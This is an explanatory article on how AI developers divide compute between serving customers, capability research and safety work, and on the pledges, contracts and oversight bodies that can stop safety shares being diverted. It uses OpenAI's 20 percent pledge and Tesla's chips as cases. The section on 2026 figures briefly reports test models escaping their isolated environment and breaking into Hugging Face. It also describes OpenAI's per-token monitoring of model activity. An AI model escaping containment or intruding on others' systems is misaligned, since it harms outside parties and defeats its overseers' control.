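# Internal controls on diverting compute or safety budgets at AI developers

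## How AI developers divide compute and money, and who can change the division

Internal controls on diverting compute or safety budgets are the rules, records and reviewing bodies that keep an AI developer from moving resources set aside for safety to other uses. The developers concerned are the companies that build the largest AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude). A company's safety budget is the compute, money and staff it assigns to making its models safer. A protected share is a part of its compute or money that the company has promised, or is required by law or contract, to use for a stated purpose. Training new models and serving paying customers draw on the same resources, and management can often move them within days. Whether a move can be stopped depends on who made the promise, who may change it, and whether anyone reviews the decision before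 it takes effect.

### Compute and its scarcity

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips over time. Engineers count it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and accountants in money. The price includes data centres and power as well as specialised chips, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes these together as Anthropic's biggest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025.

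Developers cannot buy much more compute at short notice. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company links the increase to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds that capacity, it buys short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit. It also told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Over a few weeks, the supply is therefore close to fixed, so giving one team more chips means taking them from another.

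The long lead times also bring large financial commitments. By the time it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic had signed leases and purchase agreements worth about $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing capacity and the infrastructure around it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. About 80 percent of an earlier, smaller total either could not be canceled or was owed regardless of usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* (2026). These commitments determine how much Anthropic pays its suppliers but, on the terms reported, leave open how it uses the chips. Because it owes the money whether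 or not the chips earn anything, it has a standing reason to use them for work that brings in revenue.

### The three uses

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan sorts a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models, which engineers call inference, for paid tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Capability research aims to make models stronger, both by training new ones and by finding better ways to build them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. Monitoring, which means watching models in use for misuse or for behaviour their makers did not intend, belongs with safety by its purpose, although it often runs alongside customers' requests and may be recorded in the same accounts.

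Using Anthropic's figures, Tom's Hardware roughly divides the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 into $2.38 billion for paying customers, at most $640 million for free access, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. The breakdown doesn't list safety separately. Anthropic has estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, though Gan notes that this figure relies on best-effort labels. If that week was typical, the rest of the research programme could absorb all of the safety compute by growing about 6 percent.

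These proportions change considerably in the normal course of business. Paying customers accounted for up to 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, though the two figures come from separate analyses and may not be strictly comparable. A promise to hold one portion steady would therefore require these companies to depart from how they normally operate.

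Safety work also faces strong competition for chips from serving customers and from capability research. Averaged over the half-year, each dollar of compute that Anthropic spent on paying customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue, before fees to the partners who resell Claude. The next dollar might bring in less, but it would probably bring in something because customers are waiting, while a safety experiment earns nothing directly. Competition from capability research may be even stronger. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue the same unit would earn, because the company calls itself first and foremost a research lab and serves less demand than it could. Some of that research is safety research, so the inference does not show which kind would lose compute if the two competed.

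### Why the resources move so easily

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can stand in for another. Customer requests, research, model development and the company's own use of Claude all draw on this pool, which Anthropic plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The passage describes no separate hardware for safety work, so a safety team keeps its share of chips only as long as the people who run the pool honour that allocation.

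Chips from different makers need different programs, so a developer that had written its training code for one kind and its code for serving customers for another could not easily move chips between the two uses. To remove that obstacle, Anthropic built a coordination layer that distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). In a video for investors that the programmer Simon Willison transcribed, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company trains and serves Claude on all four. He said that adapting to a new chip used to take dozens of engineers months, and that one of Anthropic's own models got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. Brown was promoting a share sale, so his claim deserves some caution. A company with less portable software could still move work among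 chips of the same kind.

Developers can't always shift resources from one use to another. Anthropic also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Staff are harder to reassign than chips, since a specialist in testing models for dangerous behaviour may be of little use in speeding up a chatbot. Money is the easiest to reallocate until a contract commits it. A company that has signed for tens of billions of dollars of capacity in a year can cut little of that spending if revenue falls short of expectations, so it will look for savings in the spending it can still change, which may include grants, salaries and short-term compute for safety.

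### An ordinary reallocation

Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware. The following illustration therefore uses invented numbers and does not describe any real developer's practice.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. Its capability teams have a quota of 60,000, its safety teams 5,000, and the group that serves customers 35,000. A quota is the most chips a team may use at once, and a program called the scheduler enforces it when assigning waiting jobs to free chips. A new product then attracts more users than forecast, and replies slow down. The serving group asks for 2,000 more chips for two weeks, or 672,000 chip-hours.

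The request goes to a capacity manager, who finds few idle machines and turns to the other teams. The head of capability research says his main training run spreads one calculation over tens of thousands of chips, so losing some would halt the whole run. The head of safety has hundreds of small experiments that can pause and resume, but she objects that she needs their results before the next model's release. The manager can't resolve the dispute and takes it to the executive responsible for compute, who sides with the serving group and leaves the training run alone. The manager then cuts the safety quota from 5,000 chips to 3,000. On its next pass, the scheduler saves the interrupted experiments, returns them to the queue and frees their chips, which are handling customers' requests by evening.

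The transfer increases the serving group's chips by less than 6 percent but takes 40 percent of the safety teams' chips. Taking the same number from capability research would have cut its chips by about 3 percent. No money changed hands, no supplier had to agree, and the board was not told. The only record is the edited quota and whatever reason the manager typed beside it. Everyone involved may have acted sensibly, but if nobody restores the quota after two weeks, the loan becomes permanent without any further decision.

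Most public accounts of reallocations describe larger changes ordered by top executives. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released a strong competing model. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025), OpenAI used internal memos to pause work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, and to encourage employees to move temporarily to improving ChatGPT. The episode shows how quickly a chief executive can redirect a company of that size, though the account gives no figures for compute and the paused projects did not include safety work.

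### Agreements that tie resources to a purpose

Whether the executive in the illustration was free to decide as he did depends on any agreement the company had made about those 5,000 chips. Six kinds of agreement can commit resources to a purpose.

| Kind of agreement | Who makes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Management, in a public statement | Management, usually alone |
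| Company policy | Management or the board | Whoever adopted it, by whatever procedure the policy sets |
| Charter | The founders at incorporation; later the board and stockholders | Generally the board and stockholders together |
| Contract | The developer and another party | Both parties, unless the terms let one of them act alone |
| Restricted gift | A donor and the organisation that accepts the gift | The donor, by releasing the restriction, or in limited circumstances a court |
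| Statute | A legislature | The legislature; a regulator may adjust details if the statute allows |

The developer can usually release itself from the commitments in the first two rows. OpenAI made a public pledge in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 was also a public pledge. Six AI and chip companies agreed in it to monitor their models, with internal teams, independent auditors and board committees overseeing the controls. As Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, so its auditors have no share to check.

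A charter is harder to change but tends to be vaguer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's charter purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director could cite those words for or against lending 2,000 chips to customers. A charter would need a number or a procedure to constrain how compute is scheduled, and few founders would want to fix a compute share in a document that takes a stockholder vote to amend.

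Contracts can commit a developer to an exact amount of spending. KSL reports that if Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, it must pay Google the difference. Google knows what it is owed and has a strong incentive to collect. The share of compute or money set aside for safety seldom has an outside party with similar knowledge and incentive to enforce it. An outside laboratory with a contractual right to a developer's compute would be such a party, and a donor who gave money only for safety research might be too, though restricted gifts matter mainly to charities and to developers with a charitable arm.

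A statute can bind a developer even if it has made no voluntary commitment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. A legislature could enact such minimums, but it would have to define safety research precisely enough for an outsider to recognise it.

### Who decides, and at what point

Four bodies can influence an allocation. Management runs the company day to day, sets the quotas and settles most conflicts over them. The board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive and approves budgets and major commitments. It normally sees allocations as totals, some time after they are made. A regulator is a public body that applies a statute, and it can demand information, give approval or impose penalties only as far as the statute allows. A court decides legal disputes, but only those brought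 by someone with standing, which is the legal right to bring that particular complaint.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. This duty permits many different divisions of compute, as long as the directors consider all three. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

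These bodies can act before a decision takes effect or afterwards. In a prior check, the decision has to wait for the result of a review. If the reviewer asks whether the law, the charter, a contract or a published policy permits the decision, this is a prior legality check. A remedy comes afterwards, when a court or regulator orders compensation, a penalty or a return to the earlier arrangement. Anthropic's share sale was subject to a prior check, because the company could not sell its shares until its registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission took effect. The cover of the filing carries the standard notice that the Commission has not judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy, so investors who later find a false statement in it have to seek a remedy. Securities law does not require such a filing before a company moves chips from one team to another.

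Legal remedies work poorly for compute because lost chip-hours, such as the 672,000 that the safety teams lost in the illustration, can't be recovered. A court could order the company to supply the same number later, but by then the model whose release the experiments were meant to inform might already be in use. More generally, Gan argues that early hours are preferable because what safety researchers learn early protects against more of the danger still to come. Monetary compensation may fall short when extra compute at short notice costs more than the compute that was lost. A court can sometimes issue an injunction to stop a step before it happens, but a complainant must hear of the step in time, and in the illustration the chips had moved by evening.

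Prior checks also take time. A large developer may change quotas many times a day, and having a lawyer review each change would delay every team, including the safety teams. The delay could do harm if a model began to misbehave and its monitors needed more chips immediately. A developer could reduce the delay by requiring the check only for changes that would take a protected share below its promised level. The scheduler could handle all other changes, including any that give safety work more compute.

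## What counts as diversion

Diversion means moving a protected share to another purpose without the consent the agreement requires. It also covers moving a safety reserve, which is compute or money set aside for future safety needs.

Diversion means moving a resource away from its agreed purpose without the consent of the person or body whose consent the agreement requires. The resource must be identifiable, such as 5,000 chips or a sum in a separate account.

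In the illustration, an executive cut the safety teams' quota from 5,000 chips to 3,000. The chips were identifiable and the move was plain, so whether it was diversion depends on purpose and consent. If the quota was only a manager's working plan, the company had promised nothing and the cut was ordinary management. But if the board had adopted a policy giving the safety teams at least 5,000 chips, and only the board could lower that number, the executive diverted 2,000 chips, even though he acted openly, in good faith and for only two weeks. His motive affects how serious the breach was, but the definition leaves it out because outsiders can rarely prove a motive, whereas the scheduler's log records the move.

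Idle chips are harder to classify. A scheduler can lend them to whoever is waiting and recall them when the usual team submits a job. If the agreement promises the safety teams 5,000 chips whenever they ask, lending idle ones overnight takes nothing from them. The loan becomes a diversion when a safety team asks for its chips back and has to wait.

### What diversion is not

If a company promises safety research 5,000 chips but never assigns them, it has not diverted them, because diversion means moving a resource that was already assigned. This non-delivery leaves safety research just as short of compute as diversion would, but it is harder to detect. A diversion shows up in the records, for example as a quota cut from 5,000 chips to 3,000. Detecting non-delivery requires comparing the amount promised with the amount used, and the two sides must first agree on how to count both.

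Relabelling means counting other work as safety work. The manager in the illustration could have left all 5,000 chips under the safety teams' name but used 2,000 of them to run a filter for abusive customer requests, which the serving group used to run on its own chips. This would free 2,000 chips for the serving group without changing the reported quota, so the label would hide a diversion. A company can also relabel without moving any chips, by counting work it was already doing towards a new promise. Some disputes over what counts as safety work are honest, since a filter of this kind does make a model safer.

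Insider theft differs from diversion because it harms the whole company. If an engineer mines cryptocurrency on the safety teams' chips at night, the company loses the use of those chips, and management has every reason to stop him. In a typical diversion, the company keeps the chips, and the people who would normally investigate misuse report to the person who ordered the move. Access controls that would stop the engineer do little against an instruction from the chief executive.

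Moving a resource is also not diversion if the company changes its rule first. For example, the manager may edit the quota on Tuesday if the board lowered the minimum to 3,000 chips on Monday. If he edits the quota on Monday and the board approves on Tuesday, he has diverted chips, although the board may excuse him. The order determines whether a director has a chance to object while the safety teams still have their chips.

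### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

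In Fortune that month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its chips through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests.

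Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Two people have made similar claims under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OODA Loop, summarising separate reporting, cites a team member who also described frequent refusals, though that person may have been one of Kahn's sources.

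Five sources told Kahn that the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned. But another said the shortage had affected the team from the start.

A figure for the shortfall came in April 2026, when the New Yorker reported in an investigation of Altman that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on memos that Sutskever and other OpenAI staff had compiled, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

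If these accounts are right, OpenAI failed to deliver the compute rather than diverting it. None of them describes executives setting aside a fifth of the chips and later taking them back. A protected share should not need an influential advocate, but Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its claim on a quarterly budget.

The team kept asking for more compute than it had, so a lack of work does not explain OpenAI's refusals. Twenty-five people might struggle to use a fifth of a large company's compute, and OpenAI could have had a good reason to hold chips back if that had happened here.

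### What the 20 percent could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. Outsiders also misread what the 20 percent was a share of. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", leaving out the words "secured to date".

Those words matter a great deal at a company that grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of chips in July 2023 and doubled its fleet every year. If it kept 20 units for alignment, they would make up 10 percent of the fleet after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three. OpenAI could keep all 20 units on alignment and still devote a shrinking share of its computing power to it.

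The phrase "over the next four years" is equally ambiguous. Kahn's source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent in each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. The table applies these readings to the same hypothetical fleet, whose size is fixed within each year, and adds a reading in which the 20 percent grows with the fleet. A unit-year is one unit running for one year.

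| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years | Share of fleet in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the fleet as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20 percent of the 2023 fleet each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 fleet each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 2 percent for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.75% |

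The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the share that grows with the fleet. Of the remaining readings, 20 units every year seems the most natural. A fleet of 100 units running for four years supplies 400 unit-years, and a fifth of that is 80, or 20 a year. OpenAI would get 5 units a year only by counting one year of the fleet's output and spreading a fifth of it over four years. It could defend that reading, but few readers of the announcement would have guessed it.

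The team existed for less than a year, so the year 1 column is the one to compare with the New Yorker's figure. An allocation of 1 to 2 percent is well short of 20 units and also short of 5. Even if the fleet had already doubled when someone measured the share, 1 to 2 percent would have been only 2 to 4 units. The figure is consistent with the pledge only if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute near the end. In that case the deadline is July 2027, and nobody can prove a breach before then. Researchers choosing experiments in 2023 could hardly have planned around such a promise.

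### From one problem to safety in general

In the summer of 2024, five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asked the company to describe how it would dedicate the 20 percent or, if it would not, to state the actual percentage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company still upheld the promise. The reply added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just one team, but it gave no current percentage. Altman repeated the point in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces, promising at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

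OpenAI was partly right. The 2023 announcement assigned the compute to a problem, superintelligence alignment, and said the company expected many teams to contribute, so compute that another team used on that problem would count. But the announcement also said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on current models, such as preventing misuse and reducing bias. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include all of that existing work.

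Suppose 10 of OpenAI's 100 units of compute were already going to the safety of current models in July 2023. Under the announcement, the company would add 20 units for superintelligence alignment, for a total of 30, while under the letter it could count the existing 10 and add only 10 more. This relabelling would halve the new compute, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it happened without a count from the company. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If safety-adjacent work counts too, the company could meet the target with very little research on superintelligence alignment.

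### Chips meant for Tesla

A dispute at the carmaker Tesla involves a much more definite resource, computer chips. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs X, a social network, and xAI, an AI developer. In June 2024 the broadcaster CNBC reported on internal emails from Nvidia, which had sold chips to both Tesla and X. According to a December 2023 memo quoted in Electrek (2024), Musk was giving X priority by redirecting 12,000 H100 chips "originally slated for Tesla". In exchange, Tesla would receive 12,000 chips that X had on order for January and June. CNBC reported that the change delayed the delivery of more than $500 million of processors to Tesla by months, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*.

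Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reported that Musk confirmed the move. He said Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on. They "would have just sat in a warehouse", he wrote in a post quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla*. He added that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100s for training its self-driving software.

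His explanation is plausible. Chips can't run without power and cooling, and Tesla was due to receive the same number later. If the building was not ready, Tesla may have lost little computing time. It still gave up an early place in the delivery queue, which had some value if other buyers were waiting. The quoted part of the memo contains no mention of compensation for that place beyond the later chips.

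Nobody had promised these chips to safety research, so the case tests the definition only by analogy. The chips are easy to identify as the resource, they were meant for Tesla's own business, and Musk has admitted moving them. The open question is whether Tesla consented. Musk had an interest in both sides of the exchange, so his approval could not show that Tesla would have agreed independently. Consent from directors with no stake in X or xAI would have been more convincing. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the chip report in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest.

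On 13 June 2024, a pension fund and two individual investors filed a derivative suit in Delaware, meaning a suit that stockholders bring on the company's behalf. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), they alleged that Musk breached his duties to Tesla by, among other things, diverting microchips to X and xAI, and that the other directors failed to oversee him. Later that day, holders of 63 percent of Tesla's shares voted to turn the company into a Texas corporation and to adopt a bylaw sending such suits to Texas courts.

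The Delaware court enforced the bylaw in April 2026 and dismissed the case and two related ones without making any finding about the chips. The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), which adds that Texas has made corporate cases far harder to bring. In September, Corso (2026) reported in *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State* that the investors were asking the court to keep the suits in Delaware. More than two years after the complaint, the reported rulings concerned only where the case should be heard. A safety team that lost its chips might have no right to sue at all.

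### Changing the rule before acting

Tesla's stockholders changed the rule on where to sue after the chips had moved but before a court could consider the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* reports that stockholders had public notice of the proposal almost two months before the vote, and that the investors who sued did not argue that anyone had misled them about its effect. Anthropic did not need a stockholder vote to amend its safety policy in February 2026.

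Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. A later rewrite dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

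The rewrite was not a diversion. The pledge concerned what Anthropic would do rather than an identifiable quantity of compute or money, and the company published a new rule instead of quietly ignoring the old one. It had also kept the power to amend its own policy. However, a developer could use the same procedure to reduce a protected share of compute, and the definition would not count that as diversion either.

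Anthropic's main reason was competition. The company argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It also argued that one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's stricter safeguards alone.

The obvious objection is that a promise matters most when its maker would prefer to break it. If Anthropic can release itself whenever competition makes a pause expensive, outsiders can rely on the pledge only as far as they already trusted the company's intentions. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition when it first published the policy in 2023. A defender can reply that the company then had some reason to hope that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and that keeping the promise after that hope failed would have worked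 against its purpose. But Anthropic could have written that condition into the original pledge. A promise to pause only if others did so would have impressed fewer people, but they would have had a more accurate idea of what to expect.

People act on such promises before the company amends them, but have no vote on the amendment. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was also a job advertisement, and some researchers may have turned down other work because of the 20 percent pledge. Legislators may regulate less if they believe developers have already bound themselves.

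There is still a case for letting developers amend their policies. A company that fixes a share of compute for several years may later learn that the number was wrong, or that a different kind of research needs it more. An open amendment also gives critics a definite decision to challenge. OpenAI never announced a cut to its pledge. It said it was still keeping the promise but described its purpose more broadly, so the senators had no decision to contest. Anthropic's critics at least knew what the company had withdrawn and when.

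Requiring an outsider's consent helps only if the outsider wants the company to keep its promise. Tech Brew, again drawing on the New Yorker's investigation, describes an example from OpenAI's early years. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pressed for a charter clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with any developer that came closer to safely building human-level AI, and to give that developer its resources. As Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. Even with the clause in place, an investor with little reason to give up its investment could now prevent OpenAI from carrying it out.

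A delay can protect a safety quota even when management keeps full power to amend the policy. If the company in the illustration had a policy that any cut in the quota takes effect 30 days after publication, the two-week rush would have ended before the cut began. Management would have had to rent short-term compute or take the chips from capability research. The delay would not prevent a lasting change such as Anthropic's. To prevent that, someone outside management who wanted the original promise kept would need the power to block it.

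## How a protected share is counted, and whether it should be fixed

Anyone with the power to block a cut in safety compute also needs a way to tell when one has happened. If the company promised 5,000 chips, checking the scheduler's log is enough. Companies more often promise or report a percentage, which can rise or fall even if no chips are reassigned.

### Four choices behind a percentage

Before anyone can check a share, the company has to choose the total it is a share of, the period, the unit, and a rule for counting work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on compute in one year: $700 million on serving customers, $1.2 billion on capability research and $100 million on safety research. A year earlier, when it announced its commitment to safety, it was spending $1 billion a year on compute. The developer could accurately report the $100 million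 as 5 percent of this year's compute spending, 7.7 percent of this year's spending on research compute, or 10 percent of annual compute spending when it made the commitment.

Work that serves both safety and the product widens the range of possible shares. Suppose the capability teams spent $60 million of their own budget on training models to be honest about their mistakes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this kind of training among the company's core alignment techniques, but an honest model is also a better product. The table shows the share with this work left out, half counted and fully counted.

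| Total used | Mixed work left out | Half counted | All counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute this year ($2 billion) | 5% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Research compute this year ($1.3 billion) | 7.7% | 10% | 12.3% |
| All compute in the year of the promise ($1 billion) | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Counting all mixed work makes relabelling easy, while counting none of it gives the company no credit for building safety into training, where it may do the most good. In principle, the fairest rule would count only what the company spent beyond what it would have spent for the product alone, but nobody can observe that second amount. An auditor is probably better off with a crude rule that stays the same every year, such as counting half, than with a precise one that managers apply case by case.

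The share depends on the period measured, because safety work comes in bursts. If half of the $100 million was spent in the six weeks before a major release, and total spending was even through the year, safety took about 22 percent of compute in those weeks and less than 3 percent in the rest of the year. A company can therefore change the reported share by choosing which weeks to measure. An annual average avoids this problem but can hide months in which the safety teams had almost no compute.

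Each unit also distorts the count in its own way. Suppose 5,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips are old ones that cost a third as much per hour as the others, and the safety teams get all of them. Those teams have 5 percent of the chip-hours but only 1.7 percent of the spending. Converting every chip into H100 equivalents removes most of that problem. Spending on safety rises when the company rents expensive short-term capacity for its safety teams, even if they run no more experiments. Counting staff shows how many people work on a problem, but not whether they have the chips to test their ideas.

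A developer could make a checkable promise that its safety teams can use, on request, at least 5 percent of its chip-hours in every calendar quarter, measured in H100 equivalents, and that product work does not count towards this share. An auditor could check that against the scheduler's records. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a much looser claim in early 2026, in response to current and former employees who said the company had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), he said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He did not specify a period or define foundational research, and he combined compute and investment, although research's share of each could differ.

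### What the 2026 figures measure

OpenAI published its monitoring figure in August 2026. A month earlier, models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more compute. At the time of the announcement, the system covered training by trial and error and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, as well as all tool use by the then unreleased Astra model.

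OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", varying substantially between kinds of work. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute and monitored 30 units of inference, the monitors would use about 6 units, or 6 percent of the total. The company did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual share. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly gives the 20 percent as a share of monitored inference, but then describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That would be too high even if OpenAI monitored all its other work, because 100 units of work would require 20 units of monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined 120.

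The base has also grown, because by November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the overhead stayed near 20 percent, monitoring now uses a larger part of OpenAI's compute than it did in August, though monitoring ordinary customer requests may take less compute than monitoring a training run. The estimate also leaves out alignment research and the engineering of secure environments, so it would understate OpenAI's safety compute even if the company disclosed the base.

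OpenAI has released less about how much compute it moved to safety research. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety while it paused some of its training. Altman told him, "We've shifted a lot of compute", as quoted on the blog thezvi. Even with a precise figure for the transfer, outsiders could not work out safety's resulting share without knowing how much compute it had before. They also would not know from that figure how long the arrangement will last.

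Anthropic released its own figure in September 2026, and accounts of it differ. Scripps News reported that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources, depending on the task, go to safety monitoring. Gan cites a 6 percent figure from Anthropic that is easier to use, because it covers safety work in general as a share of research compute in a single week. If all of Anthropic's compute spending went to research except what it spent on serving paying customers and providing free access, that 6 percent would be about 4 percent of its total compute. Scripps News may have been describing a different part of the same disclosure, so the 12 percent figure is hard to interpret.

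Anthropic's most recent disclosure was about staff. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was postponing the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This is a substantial change, but Mathur doesn't give the earlier size of the safety teams or an end date. Some of the work, such as preventing model theft, also protects Anthropic's business.

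A Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate safety staffing after the developers declined to provide numbers, according to Mint, which republished the column in 2026. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so the safety staff made up at most about 3.4 percent.

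Glass.ai's estimates could be too high or too low. It included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, some of whom hardly qualify as full-time safety staff. It would have missed employees who do not describe their work online. The three developers that responded said the estimates were too low but gave none of their own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Adding 100 people would nearly double Glass.ai's count but would increase Anthropic's own, undisclosed count by a smaller percentage.

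| Figure | What it counts | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 20% | Compute for monitoring | The inference compute that it monitors | Estimate in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 6%, as described by Gan | Compute for safety work | Research compute | One week in 2026 |
| Anthropic, 6 to 12%, as described by Scripps News | Compute for safety monitoring | Computing resources, depending on the task | Not stated |
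| Anthropic, more than 100 people | Staff moving to safety and security | No total given | From November 2026, no end date |
| Glass.ai, 373 people | Staff who appear to work on safety | More than 11,000 staff at four developers | One count in 2026 |

These numbers don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic does. OpenAI's 20 percent is also a cost estimate rather than a promise. If the company halves the work it monitors, the compute for monitoring will fall by about half without breaking a commitment.

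### The argument for a fixed share

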